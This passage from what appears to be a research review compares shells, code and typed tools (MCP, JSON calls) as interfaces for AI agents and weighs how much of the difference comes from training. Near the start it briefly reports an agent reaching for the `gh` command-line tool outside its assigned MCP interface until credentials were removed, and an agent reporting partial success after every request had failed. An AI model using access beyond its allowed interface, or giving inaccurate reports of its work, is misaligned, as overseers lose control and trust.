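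Both agents in the GitHub study had a shell, so the study tests whether a typed server is a good replacement for one command-line program. The researchers had to remove the GitHub credentials from the MCP agent's shell to stop it from using `gh`. Even then, two of the 17 MCP runs with recorded tool calls never used an MCP tool.

A set-up error can also look like a weakness of the interface. In one harness, the MCP server started with the name of its credential instead of the credential, and GitHub refused every request. The agent still finished normally and reported partial success. Before the researchers found the mistake, failed runs appeared to account for more than 40% of all spending on MCP. After they fixed it and repeated the run, the share was 12.9%.

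## How much of the advantage comes from training?

Training explains much of the difference between interfaces that offer the same functions, but little of the gap that arises when one interface lacks operations the other has. In the clearest transfer experiment, a model kept about half of its gain from training when it moved to a different harness. None of the transfer experiments compares a copy of a model trained on structured tool calls with a copy trained on a shell, so nobody can yet calculate how much of the shell's lead comes from training.

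### Two explanations and their predictions

Models may do better with code and shells because they have had more training on them, as Varda and Pai argued for code. If that is the whole explanation, developers could close the gap by training models on typed tools.

The other explanation is composition and reach. Practice can't add a missing operation to a catalogue or let a typed call loop over results, so part of the gap should survive any amount of training. The two explanations predict different results:

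| Situation | If practice explains the gap | If composition and reach explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trains equally on typed tools and a shell | The gap closes | The gap remains on tasks that need loops, filters or missing operations |
| A task needs only one call | Code still leads | Code has no lead |
| A model gets a powerful tool it has never practised | It does badly | It does well |
| Models come from different developers | The best interface varies | The best interface is mostly the same |

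Both explanations can be partly right. A loop is useful only to a model that has learned to write one.

### Training small models on code actions

After their 2024 comparison of formats, Wang and colleagues trained two small models to act in code. Their dataset, CodeActInstruct, contains 7,139 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's actions and their results. GPT-3.5 and Claude models produced most of them, and GPT-4 produced 411 on problems the others couldn't solve. The tasks include Wikipedia searches, maths and programming problems, questions about tables, and simulated household chores. The researchers favoured trajectories in which the agent made an error and then corrected it.

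They mixed these with about 69,000 general conversations and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The table compares the results, in percent, with the ordinary chat versions of the two models and with AgentLM, a Llama 2 model that another group had trained on text actions. The first two columns come from MINT, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks that shares some sources with the training data. The last two columns measure performance with text actions, which CodeActInstruct doesn't contain.

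| Model | Code: tasks like the training data | Code: other MINT tasks | Code: M3ToolEval | Text: MiniWoB++ (computer tasks) | Text: ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 3.2 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| AgentLM | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2, trained on code actions | 51.3 | 20.4 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 18.8 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Mistral, trained on code actions | 57.4 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 46.2 | 15.9 |

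Training clearly helped models use code. Mistral gained 39 points on MINT tasks like those in its training data and 23 on other MINT tasks. On M3ToolEval, it solved none of the 82 tasks before training and ten afterward, although Llama 2 still solved none.

In the text results, Mistral rose from 0.5% to 46.2% on MiniWoB++, although its training included no trajectories in that format. It must have learned something more general than how to write Python calls, perhaps how to respond to results or when to retry. The general conversations in the training mixture may also have contributed, since Wang and colleagues found that both parts of the mixture helped on agent tasks.

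Llama 2 trained on CodeActInstruct did about as well on text actions as AgentLM, which was trained for them. The comparison favours CodeActInstruct because it has almost four times as many trajectories as AgentLM's dataset.

The experiment shows that small models can learn to act in code, but not that code is the best format to teach them. Testing that would have required training a second copy of each model on the same trajectories rewritten as JSON calls, then comparing the two copies.

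### Which tools do different models prefer?

If practice during training matters, models from different developers should work best with different tools. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a study by Amazon Web Services researchers, provides the most detailed evidence. They ran seven model families in the same loop but adapted the tools to each. A model usually received two of the harness's fifteen tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

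For Anthropic's and Qwen's models, the editor was a string-replacement tool like Claude Code's. GPT models received `apply_patch`, which marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: src/parser.py
@@
-parts = line.split(',', maxsplit=0)
+parts = line.split(',', maxsplit=1)
*** End Patch
```

Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better when the researchers split the same functions into separate tools. It also confused line numbers with the code beside them, so the researchers turned the numbers off. When Grok requested part of a file, it used various names for the line-range argument, such as `lineStart` and `from_line`, and the harness had to infer the intended argument.

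The effect of a tool that runs several shell commands in one call also varies by model. Batching commands helped Gemini and Grok on Terminal-Bench 2, but it made Claude models reason more, which offset some of the benefit of taking fewer turns.

The researchers based their patch tool partly on descriptions and examples in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompting guide. Other harness developers also adapt their tools to the model. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of source code, OpenCode chooses between string replacement and `apply_patch` depending on the model, and Aider, another coding agent, has 13 edit formats.

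The Amazon researchers call these preferences a by-product of training. That is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational, because they didn't train the models they compared. They also don't report how many points a GPT model loses with Anthropic's editor, or the reverse. With adapted tools, their harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 comparisons, but this doesn't show how much worse the models would have done without those tools.

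The largest interface effect in the study came from a fault in how the server handled the model's responses, not from preferences. The open model gpt-oss-120b initially scored 42% on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had reported 62%. Formatting markers sometimes ended up in tool names, so the harness rejected the calls. After the researchers fixed the fault, the score rose to 64.6%. Like the mangled line breaks in the BFCL comparison, this fault could easily be mistaken for a model's inability to use a tool.

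*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) compared edit formats on an older Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The model solved 53% of tasks when it edited by search and replace, but only 30% with unified diffs, the format that Git uses. The paper attributes the gap to training data, which is mostly raw code without a plus or minus in front of each line. But diffs may also be harder for any model to write, however much it has trained on them, and changing only the format can't separate these explanations.

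*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) removed the string-replacement edits from its training trajectories, which caused a large drop in performance on a set of 50 easier SWE-bench tasks. Practice therefore matters, but the model lost practice in editing generally, as well as practice with that particular editor. Replacing the edits with patches would have been a cleaner test of the format.

### Do models do best in their own developer's harness?

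Developers presumably train their models in harnesses similar to the ones they sell, so models should perform better in those harnesses, but the evidence is mixed. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building other agents and scores what they build. On a task to build an agent that translates scientific PDFs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 30.5 in DeepSeek's own harness and 5.8 in Claude Code, which fits this expectation. But GPT-5.5 scored lower in OpenAI's Codex (21.8) than in OpenCode (42.8).

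Each of these scores comes from a single run, and repeated builds with the same model and harness produced very different agents, so either result could be luck. But GPT-5.5 also did better in the bash-only mini-SWE-agent than in Codex when Vals AI tested both on SWE-bench Verified. A model may score lower on a benchmark in its developer's harness, even if that harness is familiar, for example because the product stops early to consult a user.

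### Training in one harness and testing in another

Experiments that control the training give much better evidence. In *SKT*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to use "skills", packages of instructions that may include scripts and templates. Four larger models first solved the training tasks in two harnesses, OpenCode and DeepAgents. The researchers kept only successful runs that used the skills, then trained one copy of Qwen on about 12,900 runs from OpenCode and another on about 14,300 from DeepAgents.

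They tested both copies in both harnesses. The share of the gain that survives a change of harness is

$$\frac{s_{\text{other}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the score after training in the harness used for the test and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the score after training in the other one. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each is an average over four complete runs. The two SkillEval scores in the fourth column are calculated from the published shares.

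| Tested in | Benchmark | Untrained | Trained in the other harness | Trained in the same harness | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | SkillsBench | 5.8 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 58% |
| OpenCode | SkillEval | 55.2 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 49% |
| DeepAgents | SkillsBench | 4.9 | 9.3 | 13.6 | 50% |
| DeepAgents | SkillEval | 51.6 | 61.5 | 70.5 | 52% |

About half of the gain carried over each time, so the model had learned something about using skills in general, but the other half depended on the particular harness. This is strong evidence that practice with an interface matters, at least for a small model. It doesn't show that practice explains why shells outperform typed tools, because neither copy trained only on shells or only on typed tools.

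*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale, changing one tool at a time. Its most heavily fine-tuned model answered about 82% of questions correctly with the original tools, compared with 29% for the untrained model. After a change to one of three tools, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 41–57% and the untrained model's to 19–23%. The fine-tuned model therefore kept between 38% and 72% of its gain from training, depending on which tool changed.

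Training can make a model worse in an unfamiliar harness. *CoTrace* (2026) trained terminal agents while improving the harness they ran in. In mini-SWE-agent, the base model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, but a version trained to imitate recorded runs solved 24.7%. In the harness developed alongside it, the trained version solved 35.0%, and the number of runs that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64, out of 300.

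Mini-SWE-agent has only bash, so a plain shell isn't the easiest interface for every model. Nemotron 30B had a similar problem when it kept calling tools that its bash-only harness lacked. But practice may not explain the whole 10-point difference in *CoTrace*. The newer harness also helped the base model, so some of the harness changes would probably help any model.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-30B on the same tasks, one only in a harness called ZeroClaw and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The first version gained 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, while the second gained 9.5 and 20.3. The version trained only in ZeroClaw thus gained about a third as much as the other in OpenClaw and about a quarter as much in Codex.

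Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. During this stage, the model moved some calls from the general shell to dedicated tools. A model that prefers the shell can therefore learn to use typed tools when they suit the job. However, the result doesn't show that the dedicated tools would suffice without a shell.

### Can a model learn to use any interface?

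A developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each harness. When Tan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on runs from both harnesses, it scored on average 0.9 points below the copies trained on just one. The largest deficit in eight comparisons was 2.7 points. If combining typed tools and shells in training works as well, developers could add practice with typed tools without losing much skill in the shell.

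It is harder to prepare a model for interfaces that it hasn't seen. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of familiar harness features from complete harnesses that differ from anything in training. Results from *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) suggest that this distinction matters. That study trained Qwen3-4B to cope with changes to tool schemas and then tested it on synthetic tasks:

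| Change to the tool schemas | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| Changes used in training | +14.6 points |
| New combination of those changes | +8.8 |
| Stronger version of those changes | +11.2 |
| New type of change | −2.4 |
| Change to the overall structure | +1.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance mainly on the types of interface change it was trained on. On four existing benchmarks, it raised scores by 3.0 points on the interface variants used in training and by 0.3 points on others.

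The training method may also matter. In the same study, when tested on synthetic tasks from new domains, models trained by imitation kept 43% to 67% of their gain, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept 65% to 71%. Imitation may tie a model more closely to the exact calls in its examples. But these tasks changed the subject matter rather than the interface, so this is only indirect evidence.

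More varied training helps a model work in other harnesses, but doesn't remove the drop in performance. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a model with help from several related harnesses and tested it in Claude Code and OpenClaw. The model beat one trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but still scored lower in both products than in its original harness.

These results suggest why training could favour shells for a long time. Bash is nearly the same on every machine, so a model can use what it learned in training almost anywhere. Structured tools differ from company to company, so a model trained on one company's tools may keep only part of its gain when it uses another's. A shared standard such as MCP gives the calls a common format, but the tools still work differently.

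### Results that practice can't explain

Unfamiliar tools sometimes help immediately. The harness additions that Lin and colleagues developed with GPT-5.4 helped models from other developers at least as much, on average, as they helped GPT-5.4. If familiarity were the main benefit, GPT-5.4 should have gained the most. *HarnessCompass* (2026) also developed a harness with GPT-5.4 and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On tasks not used in development, Claude scored 73.6% with the harness, up from 70.2% with bash alone. These agents still worked largely through a shell, so the results show that useful additions can transfer between models, but they don't show that models can do without the shell.

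The office studies provide better evidence about typed tools. The Claude models that used `api_call` instead of a terminal probably benefited from their knowledge of web requests, but they didn't need practice with `api_call` itself. Training could help a model use the tools in the narrow ServiceNow catalogue more accurately, but only the developer could add the missing operations.

The effect of composition is harder to separate from that of practice. The best CodeAct model did better with code on long tasks but better with JSON on single calls, which suggests that its lead on long tasks came from composition rather than practice with code. However, the turn limit makes that result harder to interpret. PTC rarely raised success rates in the office study, but the models had probably had little practice with its restricted runtime, so training might still increase the benefit of composition.
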